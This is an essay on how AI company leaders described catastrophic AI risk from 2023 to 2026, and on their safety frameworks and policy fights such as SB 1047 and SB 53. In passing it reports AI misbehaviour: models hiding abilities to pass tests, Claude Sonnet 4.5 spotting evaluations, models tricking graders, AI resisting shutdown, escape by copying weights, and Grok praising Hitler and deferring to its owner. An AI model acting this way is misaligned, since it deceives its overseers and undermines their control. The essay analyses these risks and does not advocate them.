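In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its AI to lie, by which he meant making it politically correct. He wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" instead. He argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. He compared this to people choosing to protect chimpanzees they could wipe out. In 2024 he added the example of HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. After its makers order it to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, HAL kills most of them.

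This is partly sensible. Developers can correct an honest system more easily, since they can ask it what it plans to do and trust the answer. If they reward a model for hiding its conclusions, they may teach it to deceive them about other things. Researchers who worry about misalignment want honest models for the same reasons.

But the theory has serious gaps as an answer to misalignment. A system can have accurate beliefs about the world, including about what people want, without wanting them to have it. Altman's 2015 point about resources also applies, since an AI studying the universe could use nearly unlimited materials and energy for its experiments. Being interesting isn't much protection either. Scientists find mice interesting and keep them in cages, and chimpanzees, Musk's own example, are endangered. An AI could preserve a small number of people for study and lose nothing it cared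 about.

His theory also assumes that developers can reliably give an AI the goal they choose, which they can't yet do. If they could make an AI value truth, they could presumably make it care about people directly, which would be safer. Truthfulness also makes misuse worse unless the AI refuses some questions, because a terrorist asking how to grow a pathogen wants an accurate answer.

Musk acted on the theory by starting xAI, which he incorporated in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the pause letter appeared, and announced in July. He said then that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. Altman had made the same argument to him in 2015.

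There is no direct evidence that Musk signed the letter to let xAI catch up, and he had warned about AI for nearly a decade. But he gave up nothing by signing. The pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a six-month pause starting that March would have ended in September. xAI released its first model, Grok, in November, and by xAI's own tests it was weaker than GPT-4.

### Amodei's 10% to 25%

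Amodei gave his first widely reported estimate on 10 July 2023 at a *Fortune* conference. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that, when asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, he guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He didn't say how bad "wrong" would be. Anthropic released its next model, Claude 2, the following day.

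He was clearer in The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), a podcast episode of 6 October, where he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. That could include a collapse that most people survive, but NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) reported it as a one-in-four chance of wiping out humanity. The same article quotes him giving a 75% to 90% chance that "everything goes fine". The two ranges add up to 100%, which excludes results that are bad but not catastrophic. He was evidently speaking loosely, and the rise from 20% to 25% since July is not evidence that he had become more worried.

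International Business Times UK quotes him as saying on the same podcast that something could go wrong "with the model itself", that people, organisations or states could misuse it, or that it could induce conflict among them. His range therefore covers misalignment, misuse and conflict caused by AI, but he didn't give a separate probability for each.

### Why he told senators about biology first

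On 25 July, between the two estimates, Amodei testified to the Senate subcommittee that Altman had addressed. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he sorted the risks by when he expected them.

| Term | Main risks | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Short: present already or imminent | Bias, privacy, copyright, false information, propaganda | Flawed models and misuse |
| Medium: two to three years | Large-scale destruction, especially with biology; shifts in power between nations | Misuse and rivalry between states |
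| Long: no date | Autonomous systems that people struggle to control, at the extreme a threat to all of humanity | Misalignment and loss of control, with some misuse |

Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks, which he said had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). Bias was already a problem but wouldn't kill millions of people. An AI that escaped human control might kill everyone, but that risk was less imminent because most systems in 2023 only talked to their users.

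Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic ran with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, and the experts tested whether AI could supply it. The models could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected that in two to three years models might fill in all the steps if nobody added safeguards. He gave the senators few details, presumably because a list of the difficult steps would help an attacker, and offered to brief them privately.

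The date came from extrapolation. Amodei measured the power of an AI system roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number was growing two to five times a year, the speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency was doubling every year. Over a single year this gives

lowest: 2 × 1.4 × 2 = about 6 times
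highest: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times.

Total growth over two to three years would be about 30-fold to 8,000-fold. This supports his claim that policymakers should plan for much stronger systems, but it couldn't be used to predict when a model would be able to guide an amateur through a particular laboratory procedure, because nobody knew how much growth each missing step required. His forecast still turned out to be reasonable. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model with stricter biological safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

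Amodei also started with biology because, he wrote, long-term risks were too abstract and distant for lawmakers to tackle directly, and working on nearer ones would serve as practice. This is true of some measures. Preventing the theft of a model's weights protects against terrorists now and would make it harder for a future system to escape by copying itself. But a filter that blocks questions about viruses does nothing about a model with goals of its own. Amodei ordered the risks by what he thought Congress should do first, so his starting with biology does not mean that most of his 10% to 25% came from biological weapons.

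He asked the government to do three things. It should protect the supply chain, from chip-making machines to the trained models on companies' servers. It should require new models to pass safety tests during training as well as before release, including tests of whether they could escape control. And it should fund research on these tests, which he called far less developed than those for aircraft. He acknowledged a "real possibility" that strict standards would slow AI development substantially and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome", a concession few executives have made about a rule that would bind their own company.

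Amodei's supply-chain request reflected his view of the race between countries. He believed that giving up the technology would hand it to America's adversaries, and that keeping chips from them would give the United States "breathing room" to impose rigorous standards at home. His remedy for dangerous competition was therefore a bigger American lead. That could work if the United States used the time for safety, but it could also encourage rivals to hurry.

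### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic published a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A safety framework states which model abilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's was the first and that competitors followed within months.

| Company | Dangers covered | What the company said it would stop |
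|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Catastrophic misuse, early signs of autonomy | Release until it had safeguards against misuse; training until it could secure the weights |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomy | Release if the risk was above "medium" after safeguards; further development if above "high" |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Autonomy, biology, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Release or development, unless other precautions were enough |

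Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In 2023, its models were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic promised to test for this every time it increased the effective computing power used to train a model fourfold, so that it would notice if a model crossed the threshold before going far past it.

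These were the first specific promises by leading companies to stop under stated conditions. They were well suited to the risk of misuse but weaker against misalignment. The companies mostly planned to test what a model could do, such as copy itself to another computer, and had no reliable way to determine its goals. A model that hid its abilities could pass the tests. The promises also let each company keep training at full speed until a model reached a threshold, and each company judged its own results. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that disaster was imminent.

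An article on Readwise says that some of Amodei's staff feared a new model had reached ASL-3, which would have required Anthropic to add protections, weaken the model, block some of its answers or not release it. They tested it for almost a week, decided that it hadn't, and released it a little late. Amodei called the wait "painful" because of the competition. Anthropic did what it had promised, but a pause of several months would have been a much harder test.

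At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Musk's xAI, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks of this kind. xAI had not published one by the end of that year, although Musk's estimate of the danger was about as high as Amodei's. Some companies that had published frameworks later weakened them.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the companies had to respond to a bill, SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener proposed in February. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could sue over mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill covered both misuse and autonomous behaviour, so a leader who feared either had a reason to support it.

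OpenAI opposed Wiener's bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August that the bill would slow innovation and might drive engineers and companies out of California, and that the federal government should make rules about national security. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based, and that Kwon hadn't criticised a single provision. Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with what Altman had asked for in 2023, but Congress wasn't close to passing any. The bill was also less strict than Altman's proposal, because it didn't require developers to have a licence. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed.

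In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. It objected to the state enforcing detailed safety requirements before any harm had occurred, and preferred that companies write their own plans and be liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It also wanted the bill to drop a proposed new state agency. Wiener accepted many of the changes. On 21 August, the date of Kwon's letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain.

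This is very different from what Amodei had told the Senate a year before, when he recommended requiring companies to pass tests before releasing a model. The prospect of paying damages afterwards does little to deter a company from risking a disaster that might destroy the company or the court. His defence is that regulators didn't yet know what to require. Amodei later wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day produce biological weapons or behave autonomously in dangerous ways, but less clear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He had already admitted in his testimony that the tests were immature. That is a fair reason to avoid fixing the details in law, but it doesn't explain why the state should have had to wait for a catastrophe before acting against an obviously careless company.

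Google and Meta opposed the bill. Google argued that it would discourage AI development in California. Meta, which lets anybody download its Llama models, objected that the bill would make developers responsible for what other people did with their released models, though that was a reason for people worried about misuse to support it.

Musk came out in favour of the bill on 26 August. He called it a tough call that would upset some people, and said he had advocated regulating AI for more than 20 years. xAI was building one of the world's largest AI data centres in Memphis and would probably have had to comply, so his support carried more weight than his signature on the pause letter, although the rules would also have bound OpenAI, which he was suing.

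The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it targeted only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

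## 2025: Amodei's 25% and the causes other leaders named

After Newsom's veto, the largest AI developers still faced no American law written for catastrophic risks, and President Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, wanted less regulation of AI. The companies' leaders kept warning about catastrophe and named a wider range of causes than before, including unemployment and people's growing dependence on AI. Amodei's 25%, the year's most quoted number, also covered much more than most reports of it suggested.

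### What Amodei's 25% covered

At an Axios summit in Washington on 17 September 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he replied "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

Amodei reportedly named three things that could go badly: danger from autonomous models, national security going wrong, and jobs going very badly. The list comes from an unofficial transcript and the main news reports left it out, but it matches the topics he discussed in the rest of the session. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* reports that he expected AI to eliminate many white-collar jobs within one to five years, perhaps pushing unemployment into double digits. It also reports that he described new models cheating on tests by writing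 programs that trick the evaluator. According to Axios (2025), he also said that chips might be America's only advantage over China in AI.

If the list is accurate, Amodei's 25% covers more than extinction. Mass unemployment could ruin lives and bring down governments without killing everybody. A national security failure could mean a war or a dictatorship gaining a decisive lead, and most people might survive either. Autonomous models are the only item that could obviously lead to extinction, and even a system that escaped its developers might do limited damage. The 25% is therefore an upper limit on Amodei's estimate of extinction, which could be much lower. Benjamin Mann, another Anthropic co-founder, had put the risk of an existential or similarly bad outcome at 0% to 10% that July.

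Most outlets reported the 25% as the chance of something narrower and worse than Amodei had described. Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI "destroys humanity", TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described a "society-ending disaster", and Windows Central wrote of AI "dooming us all". A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put the 25% beside Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% for human extinction. Each outlet quoted Amodei correctly, but a reader comparing the two figures would conclude that he was more pessimistic than Hinton, which doesn't follow. The reporters had some excuse, because VandeHei had asked for a p(doom) and Amodei answered with a number. Altman criticised the figure in autumn 2026.

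Amodei's 25% is the top of the 10% to 25% range he gave in October 2023 for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, so it doesn't show that he had become more worried. In 2023 he named a fault in the model, misuse and conflict as causes, and didn't mention jobs. If he had recalculated with unemployment included and still reached 25%, he must have become less worried about the original causes. He more likely reused a familiar number. As in 2023, he didn't allow for middling outcomes, such as high unemployment that governments handle tolerably well.

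To address job losses, he suggested retraining workers, which he admitted has real limits, and government support for people in the transition. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) reports that he also suggested Congress might tax AI companies, an unusual request from the head of one. These measures would not help with a model that pursued its own goals. For that danger, Anthropic was investing in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Clark compared it to an MRI scan that might reveal a model's motivations, so that developers could retrain the model if it thought in dangerous ways.

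Anthropic's actions that month best fit his worry about national security. On 5 September it stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. In mid-September it detected hackers using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring them. Claude did most of the work itself. Anthropic published an account of the attacks in November.

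Anthropic's conduct on autonomous models is harder to judge. On 29 September, 12 days after Amodei's answer, it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its testers had found that the model often recognised their tests and sometimes said so, which made its good behaviour less reassuring. When they used interpretability to suppress the model's internal signals of that recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more often. Anthropic published these results and still judged the model its best aligned so far. A company that fears misalignment should run such tests, but Anthropic released the model on schedule while its method for checking a model's motives was still experimental.

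Amodei has a reason for continuing that doesn't depend on the race. In July he told the Big Technology podcast that he gets "very angry when people call me a doomer". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, recounts that Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% three or four years later. Slower progress also means more deaths, and Amodei thinks biology has become too complex for humans to handle alone. This is a good argument against stopping for decades, but a weaker one against a delay of a year or two, because the sick would lose a year of progress, while a catastrophe could kill them and prevent the cure. Amodei himself said that the risks were getting closer and that people's ability to handle them wasn't keeping up.

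### Hassabis's two dangers and his refusal to give a number

Hassabis was more consistent about causes than any other leader that year, but he declined to give their probability. When *Time* asked for his worst case in April, he named two worries (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). One was "bad actors", from individuals to rogue nations, using a general technology to do harm. A system for finding cures, for example, could also find toxins. The other was AGI itself. As systems became more autonomous, people would need to understand them, control them and build guardrails that a self-improving system couldn't move.

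Hassabis treated competition as something that makes both risks, misuse and loss of control, worse. In February, during an international AI summit in Paris, he warned that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. He thought rules would work only if most nations agreed to them, and he saw little sign of that. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's declaration, which critics already thought too weak. He told *Time* that international standards and cooperation, between companies as well as countries, were what kept him up at night.

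He wouldn't say how likely a catastrophe was. Asked whether AI systems would seek power by default, he told *Time* that very smart people disagreed. He took this to mean that nobody yet knew enough to quantify the risk. He said controlling AI might prove much easier than expected, but he still thought the risk was significant. In December he said only that his p(doom) was "non-zero".

Disagreement among experts is a better reason for giving a wide range, as Legg did in 2011 with "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", than for giving no estimate. But by giving none, Hassabis avoided the trouble that Amodei's 25% caused, and readers can still compare the causes he named with Google's conduct. They can't tell from "non-zero" whether his worry has grown, though, because nearly everybody who accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe can agree to it.

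In February 2025, the month of his Paris warning, Google acted against one of Hassabis's concerns by removing from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis had obtained a pledge that the military would never use the laboratory's technology. He told *Time* that he hadn't compromised. He said that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values might not win, and that powerful open models had made the technology widely available anyway. Someone who fears misuse by dictatorships can consistently want to help democracies defend themselves. But states tend to rush when they see their rivals arm with AI, and Hassabis had warned about rushing.

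### Why Pichai expected the danger to limit itself

In June Lex Fridman asked Pichai for his p(doom), which Fridman defined as the probability that AGI or something beyond it destroys human civilisation. Fridman's own figure was 10%. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai gave no figure but argued that the risk has a "self-modulating aspect". He said that an organisation can achieve almost anything if everybody in it works towards one goal. Humanity is much harder to organise, he said, but if p(doom) became high enough, everybody would have the same reason to lower it. This made him optimistic, even though he thought the underlying risk was "actually pretty high".

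The argument resembles a thermostat, and a made-up example shows how well it would work. Let R be the risk if nobody reacts, and suppose that people's reaction removes a share of the risk equal to R itself. The remaining risk is

R × (1 − R).

In this example, a risk of 90% would fall to 9%, because almost everybody would be alarmed. A risk of 50% would fall only to 25%, and one of 25% to about 19%. A risk of 10% would hardly change. The numbers depend on the formula, but Pichai's reasoning is generally most reassuring about extreme risks and least reassuring about the 10% to 25% that other leaders were giving.

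It also requires people to notice the danger in time to act. This is plausible for misuse, since a small biological attack would probably come before a large one and would frighten governments into acting. It's less plausible for misalignment. A misaligned system would have reason to behave well until it could take control, so the first clear evidence might arrive too late. And if AI systems are speeding up AI research, the time between a convincing warning and a catastrophe could be much shorter than governments need to negotiate.

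Then people have to cooperate. Pichai assumed that a shared interest in survival would be enough, but countries can agree that a danger is real and still want others to make the sacrifices needed to stop it. Hassabis had used climate change to make this point four months earlier, telling Axios, "Just look at climate." Governments have known about that danger for decades. They acted faster on the hole in the ozone layer, agreeing a treaty two years after scientists reported it, but replacing a few chemicals was a far smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead in AI. Pichai's argument is also partly self-defeating, because people who believe that humanity will rally later have less reason to rally now.

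Anyone relying on the public to react should at least make the danger easy to see. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and waited three weeks to publish a document describing its safety tests. The delay was short, but millions of people could already use the model. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google said it was honouring them.

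### Altman's third category

On 10 June Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay far calmer than his 2015 posts. He wrote that the takeoff had started and that the world was so far much less strange than one might expect. He predicted that people would get used to each new wonder and soon demand the next. He also wrote, "We (the whole industry, not just OpenAI) are building a brain for the world." Axios quoted that sentence alongside estimates of the likelihood of human extinction.

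Altman still raised two dangers in the essay. He said the industry first had to solve alignment, so that AI reliably acts towards what people want in the long run, and then make superintelligence cheap and keep any person, company or country from controlling too much of it. His example of misaligned AI was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their own long-term wishes. The example is fair, since the feed does optimise for the wrong thing, but it is much milder than the one he gave in 2015, of a machine that wipes us out for resources.

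Six weeks later, on 22 July, he was more alarming in a conversation with Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, at a Federal Reserve conference (*Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). He listed three "scary categories". In the first, an adversary gets superintelligence before others can defend themselves, and uses it to design a biological weapon or bring down the power grid. In the second, which Fortune (2025) summarises as "loss-of-control incidents", an AI resists people who try to switch it off.

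In the third, AI becomes so deeply built into society that people have to rely on systems they can't understand, and society drifts somewhere strange "without a drop of malevolence from anyone". Altman imagined a president who could do no better than follow ChatGPT's recommendations without understanding them. The Washington Times (2025) observed that he said people were working on the first two problems but didn't say the same about the third, which seemed to trouble him most.

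This is also a loss of control, but people give up the control voluntarily. Even perfect alignment might not prevent it, since the better the advice, the more sensible it is to follow. Competition also encourages it, because a company whose managers insist on understanding each decision will be slower than one whose managers don't. But the danger is hard to include in a p(doom), because it wouldn't happen on a particular date and people might disagree about whether it had happened at all.

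OpenAI saw a small example of this that summer. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August, so many users complained about losing the older model that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Altman wrote that he could imagine many people trusting ChatGPT with their most important decisions, and that this made him uneasy. Restoring the model was kind to its users, but OpenAI's business depends on people relying on ChatGPT, and it is hard to imagine a profitable company doing much to reduce that reliance.

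### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's main promises about the first two categories are in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it rewrote on 15 April 2025. The framework covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" ability in one of these could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promised not to release it without sufficient safeguards. A "Critical" model could open new routes, and OpenAI promised to halt its development until it had worked out which safeguards would be enough. One sign of Critical ability in self-improvement would be AI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

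In the framework, OpenAI takes both misuse and misalignment seriously and treats them as separate problems. Its safeguards against malicious users include blocking dangerous requests and monitoring accounts. To guard against a misaligned model, it would need evidence that the model's values hold up in new situations, that overseers can catch the model's harmful actions, or that the model can't carry them out. Altman's third category has no obvious place in the document. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and tracks only dangers it can measure. It also moved persuasion out of the framework, although Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that manipulation by AI was a significant concern.

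Most of the criticism fell on a section about competitors. If another company released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might lower its own. It set conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It must announce the change publicly.
- It must stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

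OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes this as a response to a changing landscape. Fortune (2025) reported objections from Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, and others.

The clause makes some sense for misuse. If terrorists can already get help with a pathogen from a rival's model, they gain little when OpenAI's model also becomes easier to exploit, and strict filters would mainly inconvenience honest biologists. The same reasoning fails for misalignment. A rival's dangerous system does nothing to make OpenAI's safer, so the two risks add up. Suppose the rival's model has a 2% chance of escaping control and OpenAI's has 1%. The chance that at least one escapes is

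1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 2.98%.

If OpenAI loosened its safeguards until its own risk was 1.8%, it would still be more careful than the rival, but the total risk would rise to 3.76%. Under a strict reading of the second condition, OpenAI could almost never use the clause for misalignment. But OpenAI itself decides how to read the condition. An internal group advises the company's leaders, who make the decision with oversight from a board committee, and they would be making it while a competitor was taking their customers.

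The clause also fills a gap in the 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with careful projects but didn't say what it would do about careless ones. OpenAI now said that if a rival was careless, it might become somewhat less careful itself. Anthropic had put a similar exception in its policy in October 2024, and promised to press the American government to act if it ever used the exception. Both companies told the public in advance that competition could weaken their safeguards, which is more candid than weakening them quietly.

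Competition was already affecting OpenAI's testing. The Decoder mentions reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The *Financial Times* had found that some testers got days instead of the months they once had. On 14 April, the day before the new framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. But when OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent on 17 July, it treated the agent as High in biology and added safeguards, although it lacked definite evidence that the agent could help a novice make a weapon.

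In the same week as his speech to the bankers, Altman defended moving fast when the comedian Theo Von asked him whether AI development should slow down. He replied that the companies were in a race and that somebody else would move quickly if OpenAI didn't. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his concern that AI could then slip away from the people most mindful of its social consequences. Altman made the same argument to Musk in 2015.

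### Musk and the release of Grok 4

Of these companies, Musk's xAI did the least to address its founder's fears. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, said it would finish it within three months, and missed the deadline. On 8 July its chatbot Grok, which answers users publicly on Musk's social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change to Grok's instructions that led it to copy users' extremist posts. The instructions had told it, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people. Nobody at xAI had intended Grok to behave this way, so this was a small but very public case of misalignment.

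The next day Musk presented Grok 4 as the smartest AI in the world. xAI released it without a report on its safety tests. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, who seldom criticise competitors by name, called this irresponsible and reckless. Around the launch, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had partly reconciled himself to it going badly, and in that case would "at least like to be alive to see it happen."

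Users soon found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own opinions before answering controversial questions, and xAI changed its instructions. The behavior is hard to reconcile with Musk's theory that an AI devoted to truth would be safe, because a system that looks up its owner's views is deferring to power. Since X has hundreds of millions of users, it also raises the same worry about Musk's influence that OpenAI's founders had in 2017.

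On 20 August xAI published a safety report for Grok 4 and a finished framework. For loss of control, the framework relies largely on a test called MASK, in which researchers pressure a model to say things that contradict its own beliefs. xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50% for release, and measured Grok 4's rate at 43%. That standard fits poorly with Musk's view that lying is what makes AI dangerous, because a developer who believed this would surely delay a model that lied so often.

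### Superintelligence according to Zuckerberg and Suleyman

Two leaders who had said less about catastrophe also set out their views that year. On 30 July Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly, and that superintelligence was in sight. He worried about who would control it. He said other companies wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which people would live on handouts from its output. Meta, he said, would instead give everyone a personal superintelligence to pursue their own goals.

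Zuckerberg says the danger is concentration of power. A year later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) still described him as fearing that centralised control would empower a small group of gatekeepers. Musk and Altman gave much the same reason for founding OpenAI. Both arguments have the same weakness, which is that distributing AI widely doesn't prevent accidents or misuse. Zuckerberg partly conceded this when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it let people download. But if personal superintelligence ran on Meta's computers, Meta would be one of the gatekeepers he fears.

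His conduct suggests that he feared falling behind more than the technology itself. He spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive to lead a new superintelligence laboratory, and offered some researchers more than $100 million in pay. In September he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but being too slow was the bigger risk.

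Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg, ran Microsoft's consumer AI business in 2025. In November he announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", which would have built-in limits and always work for people. He named loss of control as the central problem. He asked how anybody could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers, and he thought nobody had a reassuring answer. In August he had warned against AI that merely seems conscious, because people might campaign for its rights and make it harder to switch off.

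He told Bloomberg in December that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might run away from people. This was a stronger commitment than Altman, Musk or Zuckerberg had personally made, and the risk of misalignment calls for such a commitment. But Microsoft had not yet had to give anything up to keep it. Until that autumn, its contract with OpenAI had prevented it from pursuing AGI alone. Microsoft also still owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would profit from a superintelligence that OpenAI built under its own rules.

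### The attempt to ban state AI laws

The leaders' fears mattered most in practice when legislators asked what rules the companies would accept. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, though Congress had no federal law ready to replace them. Supporters of the ban argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

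Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but on 8 May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. In March, OpenAI had already asked the White House to relieve companies of state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also asked for federal law to override state laws on advanced models. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to adopt the ten-year ban.

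Amodei opposed the ban. In a *New York Times* article in June, he called it "far too blunt an instrument", given how fast AI was changing, and proposed a federal standard that would make developers publish their safety policies and test results. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas continued to push for it, saying at the summit where Amodei gave his 25% estimate that "I still think we'll get there" and that he was working closely with the White House.

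California passed SB 53, Scott Wiener's successor to his earlier bill, SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September, the day Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. The law applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on their tests when they release a model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

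SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An AI model must have helped with weapons of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human control, or escaped its developer's control. The law therefore covers both of Hassabis's dangers and the first two of Altman's. It doesn't address unemployment or gradual dependence on AI. It also can't stop a release, and a developer can largely comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

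| Company | Federal ban on state laws | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opposed the ten-year ban; wanted a federal transparency standard | Endorsed it on 8 September |
| OpenAI | Asked for relief from state laws | Asked California to accept compliance with European or federal rules instead |
| Google | Asked for federal law to override state laws on advanced models | Gave no endorsement; trade groups it belongs to opposed the bill |
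| Meta | Its lobbyists supported the ban | Called the bill a positive step that needed improvement |

Anthropic's endorsement is the clearest example in the table of a company's conduct matching its words, but it required little change from Anthropic, which already published a framework and test results. The law mostly required its competitors to do the same. Opposing the federal ban had more serious consequences for Anthropic, because it angered the White House. In October David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "regulatory capture" through fear. Musk, who had supported SB 1047, didn't campaign for its successor.

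OpenAI's request to California was reasonable in principle, since writing the same report for three governments doesn't improve safety. Its treatment of the bill's supporters was less reasonable. In October Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small nonprofit that backed SB 53, revealed that OpenAI had sent a sheriff's deputy to his home with a subpoena for, among other things, his communications about the bill. OpenAI said the subpoena was part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit and that it wanted to know who was funding its critics. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, wrote publicly that OpenAI's actions didn't "seem great".

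The industry also began spending money on elections. In August the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others announced Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light, nationwide AI rules. Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI didn't contribute. Meta set up two committees of its own, one for California. By mid-September pledges totalled as much as $200 million, and later spending was much higher. In November Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill similar to SB 53.

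Cruz's allies tried again that autumn to get a ban through Congress and failed. In an executive order on 11 December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones. A president can't cancel a state law by order, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

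## January to August 2026: specific risks, specific rules and a real incident

In January 2026, four months after giving his 25% estimate, Amodei described in *The Adolescence of Technology* the dangers he thought AI could pose. He explained how each could cause harm and what might prevent it, in far more detail than in any of his interviews. He gave no new probability, and said only that the odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully.

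He asked readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people appeared around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking ten times as fast as everybody else. This "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is his picture of powerful AI, which he thought could be only one or two years away. He listed five worries a national security adviser would have about such a country. It might have hostile aims, terrorists might hire its people, a dictator might own it, it might put everyone else out of work, and it might change the world too quickly for anybody to cope.

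### The five risks and their remedies

Amodei calls the first danger autonomy risk, which is largely what others call misalignment. He wrote that developers grow a model more than they build it, and can't predict all the habits it will pick up. A model trained on many stories about rebellious machines might come to expect to rebel. One that takes moral ideas to extremes might conclude that people deserve to die for eating animals.

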